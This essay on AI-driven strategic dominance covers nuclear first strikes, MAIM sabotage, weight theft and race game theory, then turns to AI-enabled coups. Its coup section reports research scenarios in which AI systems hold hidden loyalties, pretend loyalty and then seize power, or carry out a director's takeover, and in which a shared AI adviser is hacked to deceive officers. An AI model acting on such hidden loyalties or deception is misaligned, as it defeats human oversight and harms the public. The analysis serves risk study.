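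Pimpale accepts that no single technology would make the oceans transparent. He relies on combining several imperfect ones, with missile defence to intercept missiles from any submarines they miss. His case therefore depends on how many undetected submarines the missile defence could handle, which depends on interceptors that nobody has built.

### Building it in time

According to Pimpale, the biggest uncertainty about submarine detection is whether a state could produce enough sensors. Much of what factory workers know has never been written down, which makes their work hard for AI to take over. Missile defence has the same production problem on a larger scale. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 percent chance of hitting its target, while Pimpale imagines a constellation of about 100,000 interceptors in space. Winter-Levy mentions American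 discussions of spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

The two to five years of preparation would also give rivals time to respond. If AI sped up AI research, the leader might gain a huge advantage in software for a few months. But a rival could reach the same level four months later and start on countermeasures long before the leader had finished building. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. He expects one country's lead to grow as companies guard their secrets better and AI does more of the research. If he is wrong, cheaper satellites alone will not be enough to carry out his plan.

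The leader would also have to decide whether to keep the project secret. If it disguised the weapons, for example as a constellation of data centres in space, its rival might not react in time. But the leader couldn't threaten anyone with secret weapons, so it would gain from them only by starting a nuclear war. Pimpale suggests that a rival who saw the weapons might surrender without a fight. However, that rival would have had years to respond, and it would have to believe that a system nobody had ever used would work.

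### A strike that no one can rehearse

An attacker could test individual missiles and sensors, but not a simultaneous strike on every silo, submarine and launcher of a real enemy. Fearon considers this a fundamental problem because thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right. He doesn't see how even superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of that without realistic tests. Simulations would help only as far as their assumptions were correct.

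A simple calculation shows how demanding the task is. Suppose a state has 400 nuclear weapons. The attacker destroys 99 percent of them before launch and intercepts 90 percent of the rest. Each weapon then has a chance of 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, of getting through. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one weapon gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^400 ≈ 0.33

The attacker would run a 33 percent risk of losing a city. The table shows how this risk changes with better or worse performance.

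| Weapons destroyed before launch | Surviving weapons intercepted | Expected number that get through | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 90 percent | 4 | 98 percent |
| 99 percent | 90 percent | 0.4 | 33 percent |
| 99 percent | 99 percent | 0.04 | 4 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 99 percent | 0.004 | 0.4 percent |

In practice, the failures would probably not be independent. Suppose the 400 weapons are on four submarines, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance that at least one submarine survives is then only about 4 percent, but a surviving submarine would launch 100 weapons, and about 10 would get past the interceptors. The average number of hits is still 0.4, but retaliation is less likely to get through and much more destructive if it does.

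The attacker wouldn't know its true success rates either. If it thought it was equally likely to destroy 90 percent or 99 percent of the weapons, and its interceptors stopped 90 percent of the rest, the chance of at least one hit would be about 66 percent.

Strategists disagree about how much a few retaliatory hits would matter. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think a strike that leaves the victim with some usable weapons gains the attacker little, because even 10 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation" instead, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Pimpale's plan depends on the second view. He thinks an authoritarian government, or one already at war, might accept the loss of a city or two.

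A leader would also have to trust the AI system. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's report of where all of China's nuclear weapons were, and whether he would launch hundreds of warheads because of it. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union even when it alone had nuclear weapons.

### Stopping the order to retaliate

Disabling command and control may be no easier than finding every weapon, even though AI is already good at finding flaws in software. The American network has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and airborne command posts, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground. Winter-Levy also notes that hackers could not test their software on the real network without seeming to start a nuclear attack, and that keeping long-term access to it would risk discovery.

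Even cutting the network might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters that may contain orders to launch if the commander concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. Russia reportedly still has Dead Hand, a system that would pass launch authority to military officers after a strike on Moscow.

Pimpale agrees that these measures make it unrealistic to prevent retaliation altogether by killing the leadership. He estimates that killing them would delay retaliation by about 10 minutes, and that cyberattacks and jamming could lengthen the delay. This would help an attacker whose missiles were about to hit the silos, but it would help much less against a submarine whose position the attacker didn't know.

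### Cheap countermeasures

Fearon argues more broadly that a threatened state would respond, and that it wouldn't need advanced AI to do so. If its missiles could no longer get through, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's country, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. It could also hide weapons on the seabed or release underwater drones near ports. Russia has already worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence.

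Other countermeasures are even simpler. Lalwani suggests hiding roads under netting and building dummy launchers. A state could also keep more submarines at sea and more launchers away from their garrisons, which would thwart the peacetime surprise attack that Pimpale describes and require no new technology.

Fearon objects to discussions that assume AI can do anything someone imagines, because no defence would then be good enough. He proposes that AI can't break the laws of physics, predict which route a general will choose by tossing a coin in private, or acquire all the information needed to forecast a war. He adds that its designs for new weapons still depend on factories and on people who disagree with each other. The RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further and argues that combining sensor data well enough for a perfect first strike may be impossible for any computer. Winter-Levy is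 not sure he would go that far.

Pimpale replies that the attacker would develop answers to each countermeasure, and would do so faster with better AI. This is plausible for satellites and software. But the attacker has to defeat every important countermeasure at once, while the victim needs only a few weapons to get through. Speed makes up for that disadvantage only if the victim's countermeasures take longer to deploy than the attacker's answers to them, and netting or dummy trucks often would not.

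However, Fearon's conclusion that AI "will not" undo the nuclear revolution is stronger than his argument supports. He shows that a reliable disarming strike is unlikely, and he makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds. His definition of AGI also includes superintelligence, so he is judging the limits of systems that he admits nobody can describe in advance.

Many of the countermeasures would make the world more dangerous. Winter-Levy points out that fast-moving launchers have more accidents, and that giving junior officers the authority to fire increases the risk of a launch nobody wanted. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) discuss an even more extreme option, in which a weak state threatens to explode a hidden nuclear stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, a global climate collapse. Missile defence could not stop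 this, though leaders might not believe that anyone would carry out the threat.

### If AI improves faster than rivals can respond

All these responses take time, so Winter-Levy compares how fast better AI produces a military advantage with how fast threatened states can adapt. If the states adapt more slowly, a first strike may for a time look much more promising than before.

A rival might also miss the warning signs. It would notice thousands of new interceptors, but perhaps not that an AI had learned to find mobile launchers in satellite images and intercepted signals that the leading state already collected. This is the most serious gap in the argument from countermeasures, because a state can't respond to a threat it doesn't know about. Finding the launchers would still meet only one of the six requirements, and the attacker would have to build the new method into its war plans without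 being able to test it properly. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive, but they want governments to prepare for very fast AI progress even if they consider it improbable.

### What an AI-led state could demand if deterrence held

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its opponents in many conflicts without removing their nuclear deterrent. It might come from a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys critical infrastructure, electromagnetic pulse devices that disable electronics, or much better drones. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the leader's mercy. To get one, a state might track nuclear-armed submarines throughout the oceans, locate every mobile launcher or build missile defences that stop a second strike.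 AI supremacy requires a strategic monopoly, since a rival that can still destroy the leader's cities can resist coercion.

The "wonder weapons" that worry RAND could produce either. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, lists five dangers that Jim Mitre and his colleague Joel Predd identified. The first is the sudden appearance of a weapon that gives its first owner a decisive advantage. Mitre's example is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim can't retaliate in kind. The victim could still retaliate with nuclear missiles, so this would be subnuclear dominance.

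Mitre's second danger is a slower shift in the balance of power as armed forces adopt AI. He notes that in past military innovations, adopting a technology well mattered more than inventing it. Fearon considers both dangers too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or an attack on a rival's AI programme.

How much a state with an AI lead could gain from subnuclear dominance depends on how much its rivals care about the issue. Goldstein and Salib observe that American nuclear weapons did not keep Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. A state with an AI lead could expect to win wars like this, in which it does not threaten a nuclear rival's own territory, and it might start more of them. If the United States lost the AI race, it might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still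 defend its own territory.

Economic pressure has limits too. Winter-Levy says that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic power of North Korea. Neither advantage has brought much influence over Russia or North Korea on the issues they care about most. He calls the record of sanctions, cyber operations and information campaigns against nuclear-armed states very mixed.

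A cyberweapon that could destroy a country's infrastructure would face a similar limit. Fearon argues that a nuclear state can answer any kind of coercion by raising the risk of nuclear war, or even by using a few weapons, if the issue is important enough. Such a threat is more credible when the state's survival is at stake than when it might lose a distant island. A state with a lead in AI would therefore do better to make many small gains, none of them worth a nuclear war to its rivals. Over a decade or two, a rival could lose its allies, its trade routes and much of its influence this way, and it is hard to say when that rival would risk war to stop the losses.

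### States without nuclear weapons

Most countries can't threaten nuclear retaliation. Fearon expects that the first states to use advanced AI well will be better at taking territory from these countries, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He guesses that AI will favour defenders once several states have it, because attackers must cross open ground, exposed to more accurate fire. A country facing the only state with such AI could not count on this advantage.

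Some of these countries have nuclear-armed allies. NATO members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, so an attacker might have to disarm several nuclear states at once. But Pimpale thinks it is extremely unclear whether Britain and France would strike China if it attacked the United States. A small country has even more reason to doubt that an ally would risk its own cities to defend it.

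Without a reliable ally, a country might try to wear down an occupier until it left, as the Taliban did with the United States. This could become harder if the occupier used AI in place of soldiers and police. The country could also build nuclear weapons, which Fearon thinks advanced AI might make easier to get. A state with a lead in AI could thus dominate most of the world but not the nuclear powers, and every country without nuclear weapons would have a strong reason to get them before it was dominated.

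## What rivals could do before a leader became dominant

A rival could act before the leader turns its AI lead into weapons. While the leader is still training its models or building its factories, the rival could steal the technology, sabotage the leader's projects, attack them openly, arm itself or negotiate. All of these take time, and most require the rival to know roughly how far ahead the leader is.

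### Stealing the leader's AI

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights, and a spy who copies the file gets the result of years of research. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a determined state might be able to steal the weights despite strict security. Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and bribery and blackmail still work on people with legitimate access.

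A rival that steals the leader's model doesn't need to know exactly how far along the leader is, because a copy is useful at any stage. But theft helps much less against a leader that is improving quickly, because the leader keeps improving its models after the theft. If the leader's AI doubled in capability every month and the rival needed three months to get a stolen copy running, the leader's AI would by then be eight times as capable as the copy. If the rival also had fewer chips, it would keep falling further behind.

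The leader can improve its security, but the measures have drawbacks. Katzke and Futerman expect that isolating computers from outside networks and watching staff closely would put off talented researchers. Concentrating the work in a few places would also make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A rival that can't catch up might try to slow the leader down. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter each other with this threat. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed itself. Under MAIM, every state expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt to get sole control of superintelligence, so none has much reason to try. Rivals might begin with espionage and covert tampering with training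 runs, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that states are already in this situation and that governments should reinforce it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats these as separate claims and breaks the first, a prediction, into three steps. For the prediction to hold, China must expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, China must act to prevent that, and the United States must back down rather than risk a world war. As with the five conditions for AI supremacy, the steps' probabilities multiply, so the prediction could fail even if each step were likely.

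Sabotage also requires access to a rival's project. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), rivals can probably see and disrupt each other's projects today, because training the best models takes many thousands of advanced chips. For MAIM to last, security would have to be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists and criminals but weak enough for foreign governments to watch and interfere. A leader that wanted to escape the threat of sabotage would have a strong incentive to improve its security beyond that point.

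One objection that Michael Mazarr of RAND raises in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* is that there is no clear threshold at which a rival should act. Developers regularly release better models, and no single release is obviously the start of a bid for world domination. A rival that acted too early might start a war over a commercial product, but one that waited for certainty might act too late.

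Mazarr also points out that an attacker would have to hit hundreds of targets, which he thinks neither the United States nor China could do without nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to ending the leader's AI programme by force, but a weaker one to delaying it. If the leader is four months ahead, damage that delays it by four months removes the lead, even if most of its data centres survive. But the rival would have to keep repeating the sabotage, and the leader could sabotage the rival's data centres in return.

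He finds the threat itself hard to believe, since carrying it out could mean bombing a nuclear power. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, adds that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it. One powerful official who hasn't understood the threat could cross the line that triggers it. They also expect the arrangement to be temporary, because chips and algorithms will keep improving and a dangerous project could then become small enough to hide.

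AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends MAIM against the charge that it is coercive. On this view, a state that seeks total dominance is the aggressor, sabotage is self-defence, and international norms will adapt. That may justify the threat, but it doesn't show that sabotage would succeed. For deterrence to work, the leader must also believe that its rivals will leave it alone if it stops, because otherwise it has little reason to stop.

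### Attacking before it is too late

States have sometimes started wars because they feared that a rival was about to become much stronger. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that fear of superintelligence could have this effect on nuclear powers. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. Bombing data centres in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless.

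They still think a state might attack a rival, even at the risk of nuclear war, to stop it from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The United States accepted such a risk during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. An attack would be especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. A race could also make a war over Taiwan more likely, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

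Whether a state attacks the leader depends on how likely it thinks the leader is to become unstoppable. Suppose, for illustration, that the state values its present position at 0 and being dominated at −100. Suppose also that an attack would certainly stop the leader, but that the damage and the risk of escalation would leave the attacker at −40.

| The state's choice | If the leader would become unstoppable | If the leader would not |
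|---|---|---|
| Wait | −100 | 0 |
| Attack | −40 | −40 |

If the state puts the chance of the first outcome at q, waiting is worth −100 × q on average and attacking is worth −40, so attacking is better when q is above 40 percent.

Real attacks can fail. If this one had a 50 percent chance of stopping the leader, it would be worthwhile only when q was above 80 percent. If the chance were below 40 percent, it would never be worthwhile. Nor would it be worthwhile if the attacker expected full nuclear retaliation, which could be as bad as being dominated. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that an attacker would try to keep the war limited, perhaps by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Covert sabotage with a loss of only 5 and a 20 percent chance of success would be worthwhile when q was above 25 percent, so a worried state would probably try sabotage well before it considered war.

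Governments would find q very hard to estimate. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of it are imprecise. One government might put q at 10 percent and another at 60 percent on the same evidence. The evidence may also become strong enough to justify an attack only after an attack would no longer work. Sarah Kreps, in the volume from Perry World House, argues that faster AI development could make the situation more stable, since states are prone to miscalculate while capabilities are unclear. Faster development would help only if the uncertainty ended before one side had a decisive lead.

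### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the threat of theft and attack makes the case for racing to superintelligence self-defeating. That case assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. If both assumptions are true, rivals that can spy on the leader can keep up with it, and those that can't may attack rather than wait to be overtaken.

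Rivals might not try to stop the leader if they didn't understand the importance of superintelligence, but then they wouldn't be racing to build it, and the leader would have no reason to race against them. The leader could try to hide the project, but rivals could monitor its energy use, supply chains, construction and staff. Rivals might also hold back because they expected to win the race themselves. The race would then have to be very close, and the leader couldn't slow down for safety without risking defeat.

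Even without a war, the leader might lose control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in capability, because rivals could match or disrupt a gradual one. A sudden jump would also leave the developers little time to work out how to control the system. If they did control it, the few people in charge would have overwhelming power over their own country, which could end the liberal democracy that an American victory was supposed to protect.

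The argument applies only to people who accept both assumptions. A government that wants better AI for economic growth, or for a modest military advantage, can reject the first. The argument about rivals also has a gap. In the example above, a state that put the chance of domination at 30 percent would not attack, but it might well race, since racing would do it less harm than war. Both sides could then race for years without either attacking. Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest when the danger is large and obvious, and governments may never see it that clearly.

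### Arming and riding out the transition

A state that can't stop the leader can make itself harder to defeat by building more submarines and hiding its launchers better. These measures are useful no matter which state is ahead, so the state doesn't need to know the leader's exact position. According to Katzke and Futerman, Chinese strategists already emphasise the need for China and its rivals to remain vulnerable to each other, and China has recently been building up its nuclear forces.

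But a leader with far more factories could outbuild its rivals. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories that produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. A rival could not overcome that by adding missiles, but it would have time to respond while the leader built the factories. A state that is falling behind might also let AI decide when to launch its nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues warn that such a system could miss things that people understand intuitively, and that an adversary could manipulate it.

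In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and to develop defences against whatever its rivals' AI makes possible. The strategy, which involves neither winning the race to AGI nor slowing it down, aims to avoid disaster along the way and keep the country's options open. It is inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, when a country whose forces could survive a first strike had less reason to fire first.

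Resilience also weakens the case for a preventive attack. If better defences raised the worst outcome from −100 to −50, the attack in the table would be worthwhile only when q was above 80 percent. Frelinger and Mueller wrote for the United States, but a state that is behind could use the same approach. The main difficulty, as with nuclear countermeasures, is that new defences might come too slowly.

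### Bargaining

The two sides might instead agree not to build superintelligence. Game theorists disagree about whether such an agreement would last, which depends on what each side could gain by breaking it.

In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China as two players, starting with a prisoner's dilemma played once. Their economies grow fastest if both countries cooperate, but they sabotage each other in equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own choice.

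Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that could follow a breakthrough in AGI. Each makes the rivalry more intense. The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition often helps cooperation by letting players punish cheating in the next round. It may not help if one side could win so decisively that there is no next round. Finally, he adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control, which could give them reason to cooperate against the spread of the technology.

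The table shows how shared risk can change the game between two countries. The numbers in the first two columns are illustrative and don't come from Root. In the second column, both countries lose 2 points if either breaks the agreement. The third column gives Katzke and Futerman's numbers.

| What one country gets if | Prisoner's dilemma | Same game with shared risk | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
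| Both hold back | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| It alone races or sabotages | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race or sabotage | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Only the other does | 0 | −2 | 0 |

In the first column, a country does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does. In the other two, it does better by holding back if the other does too. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, and the difficulty is convincing each side that the other will comply. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11 percent likely to do the same. In the middle column, the threshold is 50 percent.

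*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, also weighs the advantage of moving first against the risk to both sides. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a similar comparison and calculates how damaging a race would have to be before it was in both states' interest to pause.

However, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains an argument that even an enormous shared danger might not stop a race. Its starting point is a nuclear first strike, which costs I to carry out and succeeds with probability π. The attacker gains V if the strike succeeds and loses D if it fails. To break even, the attacker needs a gain of

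V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

If I is 1 and π is 0.5, the required gain is 102 when the harm from a disaster, D, is 100, and 1,002 when D is 1,000. The worse a nuclear war would be, the more reason a state has to wait. But in an AGI race, waiting doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely, because the rival carries on. The state would suffer the same disaster either way, so D drops out of the calculation.

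This conclusion depends on the rival continuing regardless. If one state's restraint led the other to hold back too, waiting would reduce the danger and D would matter again. Katzke and Futerman think this can happen if each side can check on the other. Satellites can detect huge data centres being built, and auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips could provide further evidence.

They also discuss why arms control so often fails. Inspectors need to see enough to detect cheating, but a state won't let them in if they would also learn its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman hope that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, so that inspectors could check for one without seeing much else. That is doubtful while companies train ever more capable general-purpose models for ordinary customers. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms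 will probably make it possible to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would be much harder to inspect.

An agreement to share the benefits afterwards would be even harder to enforce, because nobody could make a dominant leader keep its promises. A rival would therefore want guarantees before the leader became dominant. However, Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, and they note that the United States has repeatedly relaxed its export controls on advanced chips. Both governments may still have time to avoid a race, although American talk of one could convince China that it must join. Mazarr recommends restraint, assurances to rivals and greater resilience instead of threats of sabotage.

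### What strategic argument can settle

Strategic reasoning can show that some beliefs about AI dominance are inconsistent. For example, someone who expects superintelligence to bring sudden and obvious dominance can't also assume that nuclear-armed rivals will let it happen. Nor can anyone predict a long American monopoly while expecting rivals to steal every important advance.

Game theory can't show how likely any of these responses is to succeed. In the table of games, changing one number, which the analyst chooses, from 5 to 3 makes cooperation possible. The models also treat each country as a single player, although companies, officials and armed forces often disagree. Researchers could measure how quickly followers copy new models and how many data centres matter, but they can't test in advance whether a president would risk nuclear war to stop a training run.

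To become dominant, the leader would have to overcome every response its rivals tried. This is less unlikely than it sounds, because the responses could all fail for the same reason. If the lead were fast and secret, rivals could learn of it too late for theft, sabotage or preventive attack to work. They would have time to try all three if the lead were slow and visible.

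## How a small group could use AI to seize power within a state

A group that wants to take over its own country needs soldiers to follow its orders, officials to carry out its decisions and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse. AI could remove this check by doing their work, which is the main reason to take AI-enabled coups seriously. The group also doesn't have to find submarines or defeat foreign armies, as a state seeking supremacy over other countries might.

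### Why rulers need other people

Dictators have more to fear from their colleagues than from popular uprisings. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik studied authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional process such as an election. He could establish the cause for 303 of them.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
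|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68 percent |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11 percent |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10 percent |
| Assassination | 20 | 7 percent |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5 percent |

Insiders are people from the dictator's inner circle, the government or the security forces, so the 205 cases include army takeovers and Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Insiders can also decide whether an uprising succeeds. In Romania in 1989, the army refused to keep using force against protesters, and Nicolae Ceauşescu was under arrest within three days.

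According to Svolik, a dictator's allies can stop him from taking more power only by threatening to replace him. In rare cases, even without AI, a ruler has become so strong that this threat no longer worked. A stroke killed Stalin, a foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein and an uprising overthrew Muammar Qaddafi, but none of them was removed by his inner circle.

Plotters depend on other people too. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) uses data on 471 coup attempts and 300 hours of interviews with participants to explain why some succeed. Singh describes a coup as a coordination game in which each officer wants to join the side the others will choose. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that plotters win if they convince the armed forces that almost everyone already supports them, even if the other side is stronger or more popular. This is why they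 often seize the main radio station.

The failed Soviet coup of 1991 fits this account. Danny Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, describes Singh's argument that the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin. But Yeltsin's side spread the story that soldiers were deserting the plotters, who called off their attack on parliament because they doubted that their troops would obey.

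Orbach thinks Singh relies too heavily on Ghana, which supplied seven of his eight detailed cases. He also points to Turkey, where plotters seized a television station in 2016 but still failed. President Erdoğan addressed the country through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. This example weakens Singh's advice about broadcasting more than his central idea, since Erdoğan also had to persuade people that the coup was failing.

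A tiny force can seize power if enough soldiers stand aside. Rose Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours mentions coups by 60 soldiers in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and by ten in Ghana in 1981.

AI might make coups more common without raising the share that succeed. Francesco Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that coups succeed about half the time because plotters wait until their chances justify the risk of execution. If AI raised a group's chance of success from 20 to 50 percent, the group might attempt a coup it would otherwise not have tried.

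### Replacing the people who can refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers AI that is better than top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Such AI was well beyond anything available at the time. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and they identify three risk factors.

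First, institutions might deploy AI that is openly loyal to their leaders. A president who is also commander-in-chief has a respectable reason to demand that military AI obey him. In one of Forethought's examples, a government buys robot soldiers during a crisis and has them trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which takes priority, so the robots carry out some of his illegal orders.

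AI might also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. In 2025 researchers could already train AI to conceal its aims, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Deception by better AI could be harder to discover, although detection methods would also improve. Forethought is particularly concerned that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit, or too little access to its models.

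The third risk factor is exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Companies already restrict access to some models, and an executive or president could demand unmonitored use of them. As AI replaced a company's researchers, fewer employees would know what its leaders were doing.

But parliaments, courts, opposition parties and rival companies would have AI too, and Forethought accepts that a small group would struggle to take over if everyone had the same capabilities. The group's advantage would depend largely on how much AI sped up AI research, because that feedback could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap. Exclusive access is therefore most dangerous after an intelligence explosion, or if a government puts all advanced AI into one secret project. AI that is openly loyal to a leader could help that leader seize power without either of these conditions.

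### Whether AI would obey

AI systems might refuse to take part in a coup, as soldiers sometimes do, but copies of the same model will usually make the same choice. Suppose a coup needs 20 military units and fails if any of them refuses. The table uses illustrative numbers to compare human commanders who decide independently with AI models that each control many units.

| Chance that each commander or model obeys | 20 human commanders all obey | One model controls all 20 units | Three independent models divide the units |
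|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 36 percent | 95 percent | 86 percent |
| 80 percent | 1 percent | 80 percent | 51 percent |
| 20 percent | almost zero | 20 percent | 0.8 percent |

Using several models helps a great deal if each will probably refuse, but much less if each will probably obey.

Real officers don't decide independently. Singh's work suggests that many will join a coup once they think it is going to win, so the second column makes human armies look safer than they are. Automation makes a coup easier only if the AI obeys the people attempting it. An AI that judged orders by the law wouldn't join a coup because it looked likely to win, so an army of such systems might be harder to turn against the government than a human one.

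Teaching AI to refuse illegal orders is difficult because the law can be unclear during a coup. A president and a court may each accuse the other of breaking the constitution. Forethought adds that plotters could use AI to write plausible legal justifications, and that developers could train a version of a model without its usual restrictions.

80,000 Hours suggests that plotters may be less willing to use AI in a coup if they don't trust it to follow their aims, since it could turn on them. This would deter them only if they recognised the danger. Forethought warns that an AI might pretend to be loyal, help a group take over and then seize power itself.

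### Taking over an automated army

If an army used fully autonomous weapons, plotters could gain control of them in several ways. A leader could give orders to weapons designed to obey him, and someone outside the chain of command could use weapons secretly designed to be loyal to him. A group with much better AI for hacking could disable some weapons and take over others. If one company's AI had designed most of the weapons, many might share the same flaws.

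Automating an army takes years and is hard to hide. Forethought expects armed forces to automate carefully, but thinks competition with a foreign rival could make them rush. It also argues that plotters would not need to control the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups. 80,000 Hours cites a forecast on the website Metaculus of a 30 percent chance that a G20 country will field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. One such weapon would be far from a force able to hold a capital city.

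Past coups by small forces are also weaker evidence than they appear. Ten soldiers couldn't have defeated Ghana's army, so the other soldiers must have failed to resist. Human officers might resist robots, which they could see as malfunctioning machines or a foreign attack. If they did, the plotters would need enough robots to win a battle.

Forethought describes how such a coup might happen in 2030. The US government puts all its advanced AI development into "Project Prometheus", led by the fictional Dr Nathan Reeves. Once the project's AI can improve itself, he replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he orders that all future systems be secretly loyal to him. Nobody outside the project has AI good enough to detect this. The military then deploys drones, tanks and communication networks with the same hidden loyalty.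 When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

The first steps are plausible. Governments have run secret weapons projects, and even without new technology, a badly designed project could give its director too much authority. AI that does all the research is a larger assumption, though companies are trying to build it.

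The step in which the secretly loyal systems enter the military depends more than any other in the scenario on capabilities that do not yet exist. The loyalty would have to survive in every new generation of AI, get through the military's tests and still work in deployed weapons. The robots would also have to replace soldiers well enough to stop human troops from retaking the White House, and no army has such robots. If only some of the weapons were loyal to Reeves, he might start a civil war instead of taking over the country.

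Even if Reeves succeeded, he would not have AI supremacy, because he would still face foreign rivals. But Forethought argues that the leaders of a coup in the country with the best AI could eventually take control of the rest of the world. They would have their country's AI lead and arsenal, with no parliament or voters to restrain them.

### Building a private force

An AI company or a head of state might instead build a new armed force. Doing so now takes many workers and a long time, so a private army would attract attention before it became dangerous. Forethought suggests that AI and robots could design and manufacture weapons without employees who might warn the authorities.

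In its example, a company automates its own work, earns or raises trillions of dollars and builds a huge network of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of tiny drones, which neutralise military and government leaders.

The company could not hide most of this. Its factories would need land, materials and electricity, and the government might have years to regulate them. Only the final change from civilian products to weapons could be sudden and secret. Until then, the factories would be legal and profitable, so politicians might see no reason to intervene. After killing or capturing the leaders, the company would have to govern a country whose army and population had not accepted its rule.

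Forethought notes that a head of state could start smaller by using military purchasing to equip a personal guard, which would need far fewer machines and could look like ordinary security spending.

### Taking power without robot soldiers

AI could also help with a more traditional coup. Forethought imagines an army in which most officers rely on the same AI adviser. A few senior officers hack it to tell everyone that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Seizing the radio station would serve the same purpose, but the adviser could also answer each officer's doubts.

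This scenario requires less new technology than Forethought's other military scenarios. It would work best if one AI adviser had almost no competitors. Officers could still phone each other or ask a different system, and if enough of them discovered the lie in time, the plotters would fail, much as Turkey's plotters did when they couldn't keep Erdoğan off the air.

An elected leader could use AI to gradually weaken the checks on his power. Governments often lack the staff to use all their legal powers. With cheap AI labour, a leader could expand surveillance and investigate opponents for minor offences while ignoring those of his allies. He could also use AI to replace officials who might refuse an order or leak it to journalists. Forethought considers such replacement especially dangerous in bodies that are supposed to restrain the government, such as electoral commissions.

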